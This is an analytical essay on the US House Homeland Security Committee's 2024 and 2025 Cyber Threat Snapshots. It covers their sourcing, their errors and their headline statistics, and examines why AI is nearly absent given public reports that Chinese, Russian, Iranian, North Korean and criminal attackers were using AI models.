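# The House Homeland Security Committee's Cyber Threat Snapshots and what they say about AI

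## What the Cyber Threat Snapshots are and how they are put together

The Cyber Threat Snapshot is a short public document in which the Republican majority of the US House Committee on Homeland Security lists cyberattacks on American targets and gives some headline figures about them. The two confirmed editions are from November 2024 and October 2025. Each came out with a press release, and the releases include some claims that are not in the snapshots. The snapshots and releases mention AI only in one remark in the first edition, one statistic in the second, and a sentence about North Korea in the second release.

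### The committee and its chairmen

The House of Representatives created the House Homeland Security Committee in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to oversee the development of the new Department of Homeland Security, and made it permanent in January 2005. The committee counts the department's cybersecurity work among the subjects on which it may legislate. This includes the work of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that serves as the country's civilian cyber defense agency. CISA warns of attacks, orders other federal agencies to fix dangerous flaws, and helps protect critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, telecommunications and hospitals whose failure would endanger the public.

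The party that controls the House also controls the committee, supplying its chair and most of its staff, who together are called "the majority". The snapshots are the majority's work. The front page of the second snapshot, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) published on its official site, carries the handle @HomelandGOP, and neither release quotes a Democrat. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Rules* let the chair hire, supervise and dismiss the majority's staff and put the chair in charge of the official website. The senior member of the other party has a separate staff and may run a separate site.

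Mark Green of Tennessee issued the first edition. He chaired the committee from 2023 until he left Congress in July 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Andrew Garbarino selected as Homeland Security Committee chairman to succeed Mark Green*. Andrew Garbarino of New York, who beat three colleagues to succeed Green as chairman, issued the second. Bloomberg Government's *Republicans Select Garbarino as Homeland Security Chairman* (2025) described Garbarino as best known for cybersecurity policy, since he had led the subcommittee that oversees CISA.

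Republican control is about to end because Democrats won the House in November 2026, and Bennie Thompson of Mississippi is in line to chair the committee again (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). Thompson told Starks that his party would first help CISA rebuild its staff so that it can support defenders against AI-enabled attacks, in which the attacker uses AI for some part of the work, such as writing phishing messages or faking a voice.

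The committee publishes a Terror Threat Snapshot too, which it last updated in December 2025 according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland Unveils Updated “Terror Threat Snapshot” Assessment* (2025). It also has a China Threat Snapshot on espionage and the theft of intellectual property, and Livesay (2025), in *House panel updates 'Snapshot' report outlining Chinese cyber espionage threats*, covered a new version of it that February. (A Garbarino report on potential AI-driven attacks, the subject of an article by Newsday's Billy House (2026), in *Garbarino report warns of AI-driven national security risks*, appears to be separate from all three series.)

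### The two editions

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 November 2024 | 31 October 2025 |
| Chairman | Mark Green | Andrew Garbarino |
| Years covered | 2021 to 2024 | 2024 and 2025 |
| Incident entries | 40 | 26 (11 carried over, 15 new) |
| Entries per year | 10, 10, 9 and 11 | 13 and 13 |
| Endnotes | 93 | 53 |

The body of each edition is a list with the newest attack first. Each incident entry has a month, the name of a victim or a hacking group, and a few sentences on what happened. The first entry of the 2025 edition is typical. The technology company F5 had disclosed that hackers working for a government had kept long-term access to its network and stolen source code, and CISA had ordered federal agencies to respond. Two endnotes cite F5's notice and CISA's directive. The entry ends with a caution that investigators had not yet officially named the attackers.

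The 2025 edition has a page of graphics before the list, with the headline statistics, a breakdown of attacks by industry, and short descriptions of four threats: North Korean IT workers who covertly get remote jobs at American companies, the criminal groups Scattered Spider and Interlock, and Salt Typhoon, a group linked to China that broke into American telecommunications companies. The endnotes start with the list, so the source of a headline statistic is given only in a word or two, such as "IBM" or "CrowdStrike", and readers have to find the publication themselves.

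The 2024 edition probably had a front page as well. The copy of its text in a state legislature's files opens with "Top key developments" and goes straight into the list. But WaterISAC's *House Committee Releases Cyber Threat Snapshot* (2024), a bulletin from the body that shares threat information among water utilities, pointed readers to "the Key Developments section", which suggests there were others. The bulletin also attributed to the snapshot a figure that isn't in the list, a 30 percent rise in attacks on critical infrastructure, though WaterISAC may have taken it from the release, which gives the same figure. Two months later, in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Green Announces Hearing on Growing Cyber Threats to the Homeland* (2025), the majority said the snapshot had highlighted "notable recent attributable threat actor activity" and gave the hack of the Trump campaign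 and Salt Typhoon as examples. That would fit a set of short descriptions like the one on the 2025 front page. So any claim that the 2024 edition leaves something out, on AI or anything else, can cover only its list and notes.

For the second edition, the majority dropped all 29 entries from 2021 to 2023 and kept all 11 from 2024. It added two attacks from the last weeks of 2024, on Rhode Island's social services platform and the US Treasury, and 13 from 2025.

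### Sources and selection

All the sources in the endnotes are public. Of the 53 notes in the 2025 edition, 36 link to press reports, from Reuters and the Washington Post to trade outlets such as CyberScoop and Cybersecurity Dive. Ten link to government documents, mostly from CISA, the Justice Department and the Treasury. Six link to company sources. Of these, two are from F5 and AT&T about their own breaches, one is from Microsoft about attacks on its SharePoint software, and three are from security firms. The remaining note gives the title of a notice from the Texas attorney general but links to a StateScoop news story.

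It is reasonable for two-thirds of the sources in a summary of public events to be press reports, and many of the reporters cited cover cybersecurity full time. But the quality of the sources is uneven. Three notes in the 2024 edition cite a post on the Touro University Illinois website about the ten biggest attacks of 2021 involving ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. That post is the only source for the entry on the insurance company CNA.

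Neither edition includes a rule for selecting entries. Most entries describe break-ins, but the LockBit entry records a police operation against a ransomware group. The month listed for an entry is not always the month the activity began. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, appears under May 2023, when its intrusions came to light, though the hackers had by then been inside American infrastructure for at least five years. The thefts of COVID relief money listed under December 2022 had begun in mid-2020.

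The number of entries per year is nearly flat in both editions, as one would expect if the staff picked roughly the same number of notable cases for each year. The second snapshot's list has thirteen entries for each of its two years, so it cannot show a trend in either direction. MeriTalk (2025), a trade publication, wrote that this snapshot illustrates "a clear trend of increasing cyberattacks" since 2024, but any support for that claim has to come from the headline statistics.

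### Errors

Both editions contain errors that a reader can catch without consulting other sources. The clearest is a wrong date in the 2024 edition, in an entry on Cyber Av3ngers, a hacking group linked to Iran. The group got into Israeli software used by American water utilities and forced a water authority in Pennsylvania onto manual controls. The entry is dated December 2024, but the snapshot came out before that month began. The entry also sits among those for 2023, and the two news stories it cites are from 28 November and 2 December 2023. WaterISAC copied the entry, including the wrong date, into its bulletin for water utilities, even though the bulletin's own introduction dates the water incidents to December 2023.

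The 2025 edition lists a breach of the federal courts' electronic filing system under the heading "U.S. Department of Justice", although the courts belong to a separate branch of government and the headline of the article cited for the entry names the court filing system. This is a serious error in a document about who is vulnerable, because it points to the wrong institution. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Cyber Threats Remain Heightened Amid Lapse in Information Sharing Authorities, Government Shutdown* (2025), a release the majority issued the same day, correctly identifies the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts as the system's manager. It also states that Russia-affiliated hackers were reportedly responsible "at least in part", a qualification missing from the snapshot.

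Other errors came from cutting text between editions. In the 2024 edition, a badly punctuated sentence reported that the Justice Department had indicted three Iranians and that, according to Microsoft, an Iranian-backed group had used malware against American infrastructure. The 2025 edition cuts the second claim but keeps "according to Microsoft", so the sentence now attributes the news of the indictment to Microsoft. Two endnotes for the deleted claim also remain, though the text no longer refers to them. The misattribution does little harm, because the endnote on the indictment cites the Justice Department's own announcement.

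The Salt Typhoon entry changed in a similar way, with more at stake. In the 2024 snapshot, the group had "reportedly" got into the networks of Verizon, AT&T and others. The 2025 snapshot drops "reportedly" but cites the same two news stories, both from October 2024. The intrusion was well established by then, so the firmer wording is probably right, but the notes do not show why. The rest of the entry is unchanged, including the remark that there is no information "yet" on how many calls the hackers accessed. The front page of the 2025 snapshot says Salt Typhoon potentially reached data from nearly every American. Both statements can be true, because calls are only one sort of data, but a reader who turns to the entry for more on the front-page claim finds year-old text.

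Two numbers also don't match the headlines cited for them. The Rhode Island entry gives about 657,000 people affected, while the headline gives at least 709,000. The majority may have used another count, but it cites none. The Scattered Spider entry lists "financial losses up to $400 million" for United Natural Foods, a grocery distributor, while the headline gives $400 million in lost sales. A company's financial loss is normally smaller than its lost sales because it avoids the cost of the goods it did not sell. This second discrepancy matters more because people quote such figures for the cost of cyberattacks, whereas the Rhode Island breach is very large on either count.

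The Ticketmaster entry lists more than 40 million leaked accounts, while the headline it cites gives 560 million customers. The larger number is the hackers' own claim, so the lower one may be deliberate caution rather than a mistake. The actual errors go in both directions, with the Rhode Island figure understating the damage and the grocery figure overstating it. They look like the work of a small staff that reused last year's text in a hurry.

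### What such a document is for

The majority uses the snapshots to publicize threats and the responses it wants. In the release for the first edition, the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland Releases “Cyber Threat Snapshot” Highlighting Rising Threats to US Networks* (2024), Green described cyberspace as increasingly a battlefield, and the text ends with bills by committee Republicans. The second edition came out during a government shutdown, after the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had lapsed. That law protects companies when they share threat data with the government and each other. In the second release, Garbarino called on Senate Democrats to reopen the government, and he published an opinion piece in CyberScoop the same day. The staff promoted one edition of the terrorism series by giving The Washington Times (2025) an exclusive look before publication.

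The cyber snapshots differ from intelligence assessments, although the committee calls its terrorism snapshot an "assessment". Intelligence analysts draw on secret as well as open reporting, weigh conflicting sources, and state their confidence in judgments such as attributions. In the cyber snapshots, the majority repeats attributions that companies, agencies or reporters have already made, usually with their hedges, and adds no confidence level of its own. The committee's rules require every staff member to be eligible for access to classified information, so the staff could in principle have seen classified material, but nothing in the endnotes draws on it.

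The snapshots are also not the product of an investigation. The same rules let the chair issue subpoenas and put witnesses under oath, and they provide for depositions. The 2025 list contains one piece of congressional testimony, UnitedHealth's admission that it had not been using multifactor authentication (a second check at login), and the note for it cites a press release from another committee, Energy and Commerce. No Democrat's name is on either release, though members of both parties can put their names to a report. The title page of the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), for example, lists both the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat.

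Once published, a snapshot carries some of the authority of Congress. A government e-mail bulletin, *House Homeland releases “Cyber Threat Snapshot” highlighting rising threats to US networks*, repeated sentences from the 2024 release almost unchanged. MeriTalk reported that malicious cyber activity from China rose 150 percent in 2024, "according to the snapshot." The committee's majority had taken that figure from CrowdStrike, a company that sells protection against such activity.

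## What the snapshots say about AI, adversary by adversary

The two lists cover 55 different incidents, and the one remark about AI is in the entry on a Chinese hack of Microsoft's e-mail software in January 2021. Only the release's sentence on North Korea ties AI to another adversary. (The statistic on the front page of the 2025 edition, that one in six data breaches involved AI-driven attacks, names no adversary.)

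| Adversary | Entries in the 2024 edition | Entries in the 2025 edition | Mentions of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | 5 | One remark in the 2024 list |
| Russian government | 0 | 1 | None |
| Iran | 2 | 1 | None |
| North Korea | 2 | 0 (a description on the front page) | One sentence in the 2025 release |
| Criminal groups, other attackers and unknown attackers | 27 | 19 | None |

The counts follow the majority's attributions, including those it hedged. The last row includes two ransomware groups that the majority called Russian, because nothing in their entries links them to the Russian government.

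### China

China has more entries than any other government in both editions. Several of the intrusions began with flaws in widely used software. In July 2025, three Chinese groups used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint to break into more than 400 organizations, including the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. Other hackers used stolen keys. The group Storm-0558 used one in 2023 to read senior American officials' email, and in December 2024 hackers used another to get into Treasury workstations through BeyondTrust, which supplied the department's remote technical support.

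None of the entries on Volt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and Salt Typhoon involves AI. Volt Typhoon avoided malware and "lived off the land", using tools already on its victims' systems, which makes an intruder hard to tell from a legitimate user. Flax Typhoon took over internet-connected cameras and storage devices. Salt Typhoon got into telecommunications networks through backdoors, spied on police wiretapping requests, and reached the phones of presidential candidates.

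The exception is the oldest entry in the 2024 edition. A state-sponsored group in China exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, software many organizations use to run their own e-mail, and got into at least 30,000 servers. The entry ends with a remark that people believe the attacks were "used for espionage and potentially artificial intelligence."

The endnote for this remark cites an August 2021 story by NPR, the American public radio network. In it, officials and outside experts suspected that China was collecting enormous amounts of data to train better AI systems, and that the Exchange hack served this purpose. So the only AI remark in either list is about a possible motive for an attack, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the hackers used AI to break in.

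The AI motive was also only a suspicion. E-mail from tens of thousands of organizations is valuable to a spy agency even if no one trains a model on it, so the size of the theft is weak evidence of an AI project. The majority kept some of the doubt by writing "potentially", but didn't say who held the belief. The second edition does not include the remark.

Evidence that Chinese hackers were using AI was public before either edition came out. In February 2024, nine months before the first, Microsoft and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) announced that they had found five state-linked groups using OpenAI's models. Two were from China, and one each was from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Chinese groups had used the models for tasks such as translating technical papers, looking up public information and fixing code. This was fairly clerical help, and Microsoft reported that it had not yet seen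 a significant attack that relied on the models.

Chinese hackers' uses of AI had grown by the second edition. Google reported in January 2025 that Chinese groups had asked its Gemini model how to move deeper into a network after breaking in and how to avoid detection. In August 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described a Chinese hacker who had used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government systems. The snapshot may have left that case out because the targets were not American. Anthropic's better-known report on a partly autonomous Chinese operation came out in November, too late for the second edition. It is the subject of the House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

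### Russia

The 2024 list has no operations by the Russian government, but it has two by criminal groups that the majority called Russian. One group, CLoP, exploited a flaw in the file-transfer tool MOVEit in 2023 and got 632,000 e-mail addresses at the Justice and Defense Departments. The other, REvil, spread ransomware in 2021 through fake updates to Kaseya's software, hit more than 1,500 of the company's clients, and demanded $70 million. The Russian state is absent partly because the list begins just after December 2020, when the best-known Russian intrusion of the period, through SolarWinds software, came to light.

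The 2025 edition's only entry for Russia is the breach of the federal courts' filing system. The hackers reportedly exploited unpatched weaknesses known since at least 2020, and they may have taken sealed case files from at least 12 district courts. The entry does not mention AI, and an attacker does not need AI to exploit weaknesses that have been known for years.

By then, though, the Russian military intelligence group in the February 2024 findings had used OpenAI's models to research satellite communications and radar. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that sent requests to a language model and ran the commands that came back. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to the same group. This is a more direct use of AI than anything in the February 2024 findings, because the model supplied part of the attack during the attack itself. But the targets were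 Ukrainian officials, so this case, too, falls outside a list of attacks on Americans.

### Iran

In both editions, the main entry on Iran is the theft of e-mails from Donald Trump's 2024 presidential campaign. The hackers used spear-phishing, which is sending a deceptive message written for a particular person, and got in through a senior staff member's account. They also targeted the Biden and Harris campaigns, government officials, lobbyists, think tanks and journalists. The 2024 edition has a second entry on Iran, about attacks on water utilities by the group Cyber Av3ngers.

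The lack of any mention of AI is hardest to explain in the Iran entries, because public reports had already connected AI to hackers behind them. In October 2024, about a month before the first snapshot, OpenAI reported that Cyber Av3ngers had used ChatGPT to research industrial control devices, the kind of equipment the group had tampered with in Pennsylvania. The hackers had asked for default passwords, among other things. OpenAI did not connect these questions to the Pennsylvania attack, and it judged that the answers gave the group little it could not have found with an ordinary search. The entry could still have included a sentence on this, since it already mentions the sanctions that the Treasury imposed months after the attack.

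The campaign e-mails are a similar case. Google had linked the phishing of both presidential campaigns to APT42, an Iranian group. In January 2025 Google reported that Iranian groups were the heaviest government-backed users of Gemini, and that APT42 had used it to prepare phishing messages. Google did not find that Gemini played any part in the theft from the Trump campaign, but the method described in the entry is phishing, which is what APT42 reportedly used Gemini for. When the majority reprinted the entry in October 2025, it tightened the wording and added nothing about AI.

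### North Korea

The two North Korean entries, both from 2022, appear only in the 2024 edition. In one, the Lazarus Group stole about $620 million in cryptocurrency through a weak point in the network behind a blockchain game. In the other, prosecutors charged a North Korean named Rim Jong Hyok with ransomware attacks on 17 hospitals and other health facilities in 11 states. According to the entry, these intrusions helped North Korean military intelligence hack two US Air Force bases.

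The 2025 list has no North Korean incident. On the front page, the House Homeland Security Committee described North Korea's scheme to place undercover IT workers in American companies but didn't mention AI. In the release for that edition, the House Homeland Security Committee's *THREAT SNAPSHOT* (2025), the majority wrote that "with advancements" in AI, North Korea had deployed such workers, "in part, using AI as a force multiplier", military jargon for something that lets the same number of people do more. The majority gave no example or source.

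The wording wrongly suggests that progress in AI brought about the scheme. The front page dates the scheme's discovery to 2022. In a letter to LinkedIn, Ogles (2026), the Tennessee Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, cited guidance on these workers that the State Department, the Treasury and the FBI had issued on 16 May 2022. ChatGPT came out six months later. The workers were getting jobs before they had chatbots, though AI could make the work easier and open it to less skilled people.

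Threat reports from 2025 show how it does so. Microsoft published one on these workers in June and Anthropic another in August, and Google had covered them in January. Together they describe help at nearly every stage of employment:

1. The worker takes on a false identity, often a real American's. Microsoft found workers using image tools to put their own faces on stolen identity documents and to make their photographs look more professional.
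2. The worker applies for jobs. A chatbot can write a résumé and a cover letter to match each advertisement, so one person can send out many plausible applications. Google found North Korean users drafting cover letters and researching jobs with Gemini.
3. The worker gets through the interview. Microsoft reported experiments with voice-changing software, and Anthropic found workers using Claude to pass coding tests.
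4. The employer sends out a laptop. Typically an accomplice in the United States receives it and keeps it switched on, and the worker controls it from abroad. This step needs no AI.
5. The worker keeps the job. According to Anthropic, some workers relied on Claude to write the code their employers wanted and to communicate with colleagues in professional English. They did not seem able to do either on their own.

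North Korea used to train its IT workers for years before sending them out, and the number it could train limited the size of the scheme. Anthropic concluded that AI had removed this limit. That is probably too strong, since Anthropic could see what its own users typed but not how many workers North Korea had or how they were trained. Its evidence does support the weaker claim that people with little skill were holding technical jobs with a chatbot's help. The majority's phrase "force multiplier" is a fair summary of that weaker claim, although the sentence containing it gets the history wrong.

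Unlike most of the threats the snapshots list, the scheme also involves a worker who enters with the employer's permission and may do acceptable work for months. The harm is that the wages go to the North Korean government and the worker gains access to the company. Ogles wrote that the operations place people inside "sensitive corporate environments". He planned a February 2026 hearing on the workers, and the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Requests Testimony from LinkedIn, Amazon, Palo Alto Networks* (2026) lists the funding of North Korea's weapons program as one of the concerns.

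### Criminal groups

Criminals account for many of the remaining entries, and their methods are mostly old. DarkSide got into Colonial Pipeline in 2021 with a single password for a remote-access system that lacked multifactor authentication. An 18-year-old got into Uber in 2022 by pretending to be one of its IT staff. The 2024 attack on the hospital chain Ascension began when an employee downloaded malware from a phishing message.

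The newer entries are often vaguer about method. The entry on Interlock's attack on St. Paul, Minnesota, which shut down the city's networks for more than a month, gives the amount of data stolen but not how the attackers got in. Scattered Spider, a loose group of young people in the United States and Britain, attacked Hawaiian Airlines, the insurer Aflac and United Natural Foods. The majority described only the ransomware and extortion that follow the group's break-ins. Its members get in through social engineering, which means they deceive employees, often by posing as colleagues who need help with a login. This method appears only in the title of an article in the endnotes.

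AI could plausibly also help criminals deceive employees, by copying a voice or writing a convincing message, but none of the entries claims that it did. The strongest public evidence on criminals and AI before the second snapshot was a different case, which Anthropic reported in August 2025, two months earlier. A single criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and to extort them. Claude helped choose which data to take, set the ransoms and write the threats. Some demands exceeded $500,000. This was clearly an AI-enabled attack, and the victims included the kinds of organization the majority worries about most.

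### Why AI is nearly absent

The snapshots contain little about AI largely because of how the majority built its lists. An entry needs a name for its heading and some known damage to describe. Anthropic did not name the 17 organizations in the extortion case, so the majority had no victim to list. Most of the AI use that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google reported was preparation, such as research and drafting, and the companies could rarely match it to a particular break-in. They saw it because they could inspect accounts on their own services. An investigator who examines a hospital's servers after an attack finds the phishing message, but usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it.

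The entries also contain little about technique of any sort. Nine of the thirteen for 2025, including those on Nevada's state government and Yale New Haven Health, do not explain how the attackers first got in. Entries that omit this would be unlikely to record whether the attackers used AI to find a way in.

The other possibility is that the staff overlooked the evidence, as the Iranian entries suggest. OpenAI's findings concerned a group already in the 2024 list, and Google's concerned the phishing of campaigns already in the 2025 list, so in both cases the staff could have added a sentence to an existing entry. Hurried reuse of old text produced errors elsewhere in the second edition, and it would also explain an entry that nobody had checked against a year of new reports.

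Neither explanation works for the North Korean workers. Their description is on the front page, where the majority was summarizing threats in general and did not need a particular victim. The staff also plainly knew about the AI connection, since the release came out the same day. The most likely reason for the omission is space, because each of the four descriptions on that page is a single sentence. Overall, the gap is probably due mostly to the format and partly to carelessness in the Iranian entries. There is no sign that the majority had looked at AI's role in these attacks and concluded it was small.

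### The September 2026 report

The report that Newsday covered on 11 September 2026 matches in date and subject the *25th Anniversary Report*, which the House Homeland Security Committee listed for the day before and which covers national security improvements and domestic threats since the attacks of 2001. It is not a third Cyber Threat Snapshot. It runs to 103 pages and, by Newsday's account, discusses AI at much greater length than either snapshot did. The committee warned that AI can help attackers scout targets, deceive people, find software flaws and write malicious code, and that it lets unsophisticated attackers attempt what once took far more resources. It expected the gap between AI that assists a hacker and AI that carries out much of an operation itself to "continue to narrow". It also credited AI with helping defenders, for example by spotting suspicious activity. Unlike the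 snapshots, which name dozens of attacks and hardly mention AI, the passages that Newsday quoted describe what AI makes possible and name no attack.

There seems to be no 2026 edition of the snapshot. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection* page, which lists its releases on the subject, includes the October 2025 edition and nothing similar after it up to 3 December 2026. But the list has no items between 31 July and 18 November 2026, the time of year when both earlier editions came out, so it does not quite rule one out.

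## The statistics and where they come from

The only AI statistic in either snapshot is on the front page of the 2025 edition: "One in six data breaches in 2025 involved attacks driven by artificial intelligence." The majority credited it to IBM, which sells security software and services and publishes a yearly study of what data breaches cost.

IBM's own number, from its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, is 16 percent, slightly less than one in six. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organizations that had suffered a breach. IBM paid for the work, analyzed the results and published them.

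### The one-in-six figure

The breaches took place between March 2024 and February 2025. Ten of those twelve months were in 2024, so "in 2025" is the year of the report. The organizations came from 17 industries and 16 countries and regions, and 11 percent of them, or about 66, were American.

IBM also excluded very small and very large breaches. Those it studied exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records. The best-known breaches in the snapshot's list are far too big to qualify. UnitedHealth's affected 100 million people, Yale New Haven Health's 5.6 million and TransUnion's nearly 4.5 million. The AI statistic therefore describes mid-sized breaches, mostly abroad and mostly in 2024, although it appears above a list of prominent American ones.

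Sixteen percent of 600 is 96 breaches. Attackers used AI to write phishing or other messages in 37 percent of these and used deepfakes, which are synthetic voices, pictures or videos of real people, in 35 percent, or roughly 35 breaches each. IBM did not break down the rest.

The phrase "driven by" AI suggests that AI ran the operation. Few people would use it for an attack in which a criminal had a chatbot polish an e-mail and did everything else by hand. The majority took the wording from the heading on IBM's summary page, "Number of breaches involving AI-driven attacks", which is the least careful of IBM's three versions. The paragraph under that heading has the plainer "attackers using AI". In its press release for the study, IBM (2025) was more careful still and gave the figure as a share of "breaches studied".

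It is also unclear how the people interviewed could tell whether attackers had used AI. IBM did not publish the question. A company can be fairly sure that a call was a deepfake once it learns that its finance director never made it, but there is seldom such proof that AI wrote a phishing e-mail. IBM reported that 8 and 11 percent of organizations were unsure on two other questions, about attacks on companies' own AI systems and about AI that staff used without permission, but it gave no such figure for attackers' use of AI. Victims may have blamed AI for well-written messages that people wrote, or failed to notice when attackers did use AI, so the true share could be higher or lower than 16 percent.

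IBM warned readers not to apply margins of error to the study's results because its sampling was not scientific. It also believed that the sample leaned toward organizations with more mature security programs. Readers therefore can't project the 16 percent onto all breaches. The study also gives little reason to think that AI made breaches worse that year. Breaches in which attackers used AI cost $4.49 million on average, compared with $4.44 million for all breaches.

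### IBM's 2026 figure

The share was higher in the next study, IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (July 2026), which found that one in four malicious breaches involved AI, an increase of 56 percent. The AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, about $1 million more than the average for all breaches. The study covered 602 organizations from March 2025 to February 2026. This figure is the better one to use for 2025, since ten of the study's twelve months fall in that year, but it did not exist when the majority compiled the snapshot.

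Attackers also seem to have changed how they use AI. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reported that 45 percent of the AI attacks used AI for social engineering and 19 percent used AI-generated malware, a category missing from the breakdown published a year earlier.

The 56 percent increase is harder to accept. IBM apparently compared the two shares directly, since 25 is 56 percent more than 16. But the 16 percent was a share of all breaches, and only 51 percent of the breaches in that study were malicious. Human error and IT failures caused the rest. AI-enabled attacks are malicious by definition, so they made up about 31 percent of the malicious breaches in the earlier study (16 divided by 51). As a share of malicious breaches, they fell from about 31 percent to 25 percent.

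IBM may have worded one of the two results loosely. IBM's release for Britain, *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), gives the same finding as more than one in four organizations and does not mention malicious breaches. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives a third version, as a share of organizations that had experienced a malicious attack. If both years' figures are shares of all the organizations studied, they do show an increase, though IBM recruits a different set of organizations each year. A rise would fit the AI companies' own reports of growing misuse, but its size is unknown.

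### The other headline statistics

Companies that sell security products also supplied most of the other figures on the front page. The two figures on China come from CrowdStrike (2025), and the one on Iran comes from Nozomi Networks' *Threat Actor Activity Related to the Iran Conflict* (2025). IBM (2025) published the figure on critical infrastructure in April, when it announced the results of a separate study.

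| Claim in the 2025 snapshot | Source | What the source counted |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese malicious activity rose 150% in 2024 | CrowdStrike | Activity it observed and attributed to Chinese groups |
| Chinese attacks on four sectors rose 300% | CrowdStrike | The same, by sector |
| Iranian attacks rose 133% | Nozomi Networks | Attacks in data from participating customers |
| 70% of attacks in 2024 involved critical infrastructure | IBM | Cases its response team handled, worldwide |
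| The average US breach cost $10 million | IBM | Estimates from about 66 American organizations |
| Salt Typhoon targeted 80 countries | A joint government advisory and the FBI | Countries targeted by one group |
| Major attacks on state and local governments in at least 44 states | Apparently none | Unknown |

In the release the majority named CrowdStrike as the source of the 150 percent and gave no source for the other numbers.

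### Iran: 12 attacks, then 28

Nozomi Networks sells security monitoring for industrial equipment. Some customers let it collect anonymized data from their networks, and its researchers searched that data for attacks by known Iranian groups. They counted 12 in March and April 2025 and 28 in May and June, a 133 percent increase.

With counts this small, one or two attacks change the percentage a great deal. The rise would have been 100 percent if Nozomi had seen 14 attacks in the spring instead of 12, and 180 percent if it had seen 10.

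Chance alone probably does not explain the jump from 12 attacks to 28. If the attacks were independent and the underlying rate had stayed the same, 40 attacks would split at least this unevenly only about one time in sixty. Still assuming independence, the counts are compatible with a true increase of anything from under 20 percent to over 300 percent. The real uncertainty is larger, because one campaign can hit several companies at once. Iranian groups probably became more active against Nozomi's customers, but the data aren't enough to tell by how much.

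The count also seems to include failed attacks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the groups "tried to breach" at least ten American companies, and The Record's *Iranian APTs increased activity against US industries in late spring, researchers say* noted that Nozomi did not name the companies or describe the attacks. Nozomi presented the finding as a trend among its customers and gave both counts, so readers could judge it. The majority shortened it to "Iranian cyberattacks surged 133%", which reads as a measure of all Iranian cyberattacks.

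Nozomi watches industrial networks, so it would also miss much of what Iranian hackers do. In a fact sheet that June, CISA (2025) warned of defaced websites, leaks of stolen data and floods of junk traffic meant to knock websites offline. Nozomi's data would not have included these or the phishing of the presidential campaigns.

The majority linked the rise to American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. The strikes began in mid-June, after most of the May and June period had passed, so a two-month total cannot show whether the cyberattacks followed them. *Chinese Cyber Espionage Surges 150%, House Committee Warns* (Smith, 2025), a trade-site article about the snapshot, reports the comparison between two periods as an increase "between March and June 2025".

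### China

According to CrowdStrike's press release, Chinese operations rose by 150 percent in 2024, and attacks on financial services, media, manufacturing and industrial companies rose "up to 300%". The majority dropped "up to", which presented the top of a range as the figure for all four sectors. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2025) gives the range as 200 to 300 percent. It also includes a figure that the majority left out, a 50 percent rise in activity in government, technology and telecommunications, the three sectors that Chinese groups target most.

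That number is more relevant to much of the snapshot, since the Salt Typhoon and Treasury entries concern telecommunications and government. The larger percentages are for sectors where Chinese groups had been less active, and as with Iran, a large percentage increase is easier to reach from a lower starting point. But CrowdStrike's counts are probably much bigger than Nozomi's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Cyber Espionage Jumps 150%, CrowdStrike Finds* (2025) reported that CrowdStrike had blocked more than 330 intrusion attempts by Chinese groups.

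Some of the growth could come from better detection. CrowdStrike identified seven new Chinese groups in 2024, and a company that gets better at recognizing Chinese hackers will count more of them even if their activity stays level. It will also count more if it gains customers. In its next annual report, CrowdStrike (2026) put the increase in China-linked intrusions at 38 percent, a much slower rate of growth.

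### Critical infrastructure and the industry chart

The 70 percent figure comes from X-Force, the IBM security team that organizations call in after an attack. IBM reported that 70 percent of the attacks the team responded to in 2024 were against critical infrastructure organizations. The cases came from all over the world, and only 24 percent were in North America.

In the release, the House Committee on Homeland Security said that private companies own or operate most of "our nation's critical infrastructure" and that 70 percent of attacks "involved this infrastructure". The second claim is false on IBM's data. Only 24 percent of the cases were in North America, so no more than 24 percent can have involved American infrastructure.

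"Critical infrastructure" is also broader here than most readers would expect. In the snapshot's industry chart, manufacturing accounts for 26 percent of attacks and finance and insurance for 23 percent, leaving 51 percent for all other industries. If the chart and the 70 percent describe the same cases, IBM must have counted factories, banks or insurers as critical infrastructure. The US government also counts financial services and some manufacturing, but energy, transportation and healthcare together account for only 22 percent of attacks in the chart.

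Smith credited the chart to CrowdStrike, but the numbers are almost certainly from IBM's X-Force team. Caridi (2025), in *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2025 highlights attackers steal, and sell, user identities*, reports that manufacturing accounted for 26 percent of the team's incidents in 2024. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) repeats that figure and gives finance and insurance 23 percent. The smaller categories also match. According to IBM, wholesale rose sixfold to 6 percent in 2025, which implies 1 percent in 2024, the same figure as in the chart. The chart also uses IBM's unusual category "professional, business, and consumer services".

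The majority probably credited IBM correctly. The front page has nine statistics, counting the chart, and eight source labels. Two labels are for CrowdStrike, which matches the two claims about China. Three are for IBM, but only two of the other claims come from IBM's breach study, so the third label most likely belongs to the chart.

Like the 70 percent figure, the chart covers IBM's cases worldwide. In 2025, 68 percent of X-Force's manufacturing cases were in the Asia-Pacific region and 23 percent were in North America. If 2024 was similar, the chart's largest bar mostly represents attacks on Asia-Pacific manufacturers. The chart has no bar for government, although at least nine of the 26 incident entries include a government body among the victims.

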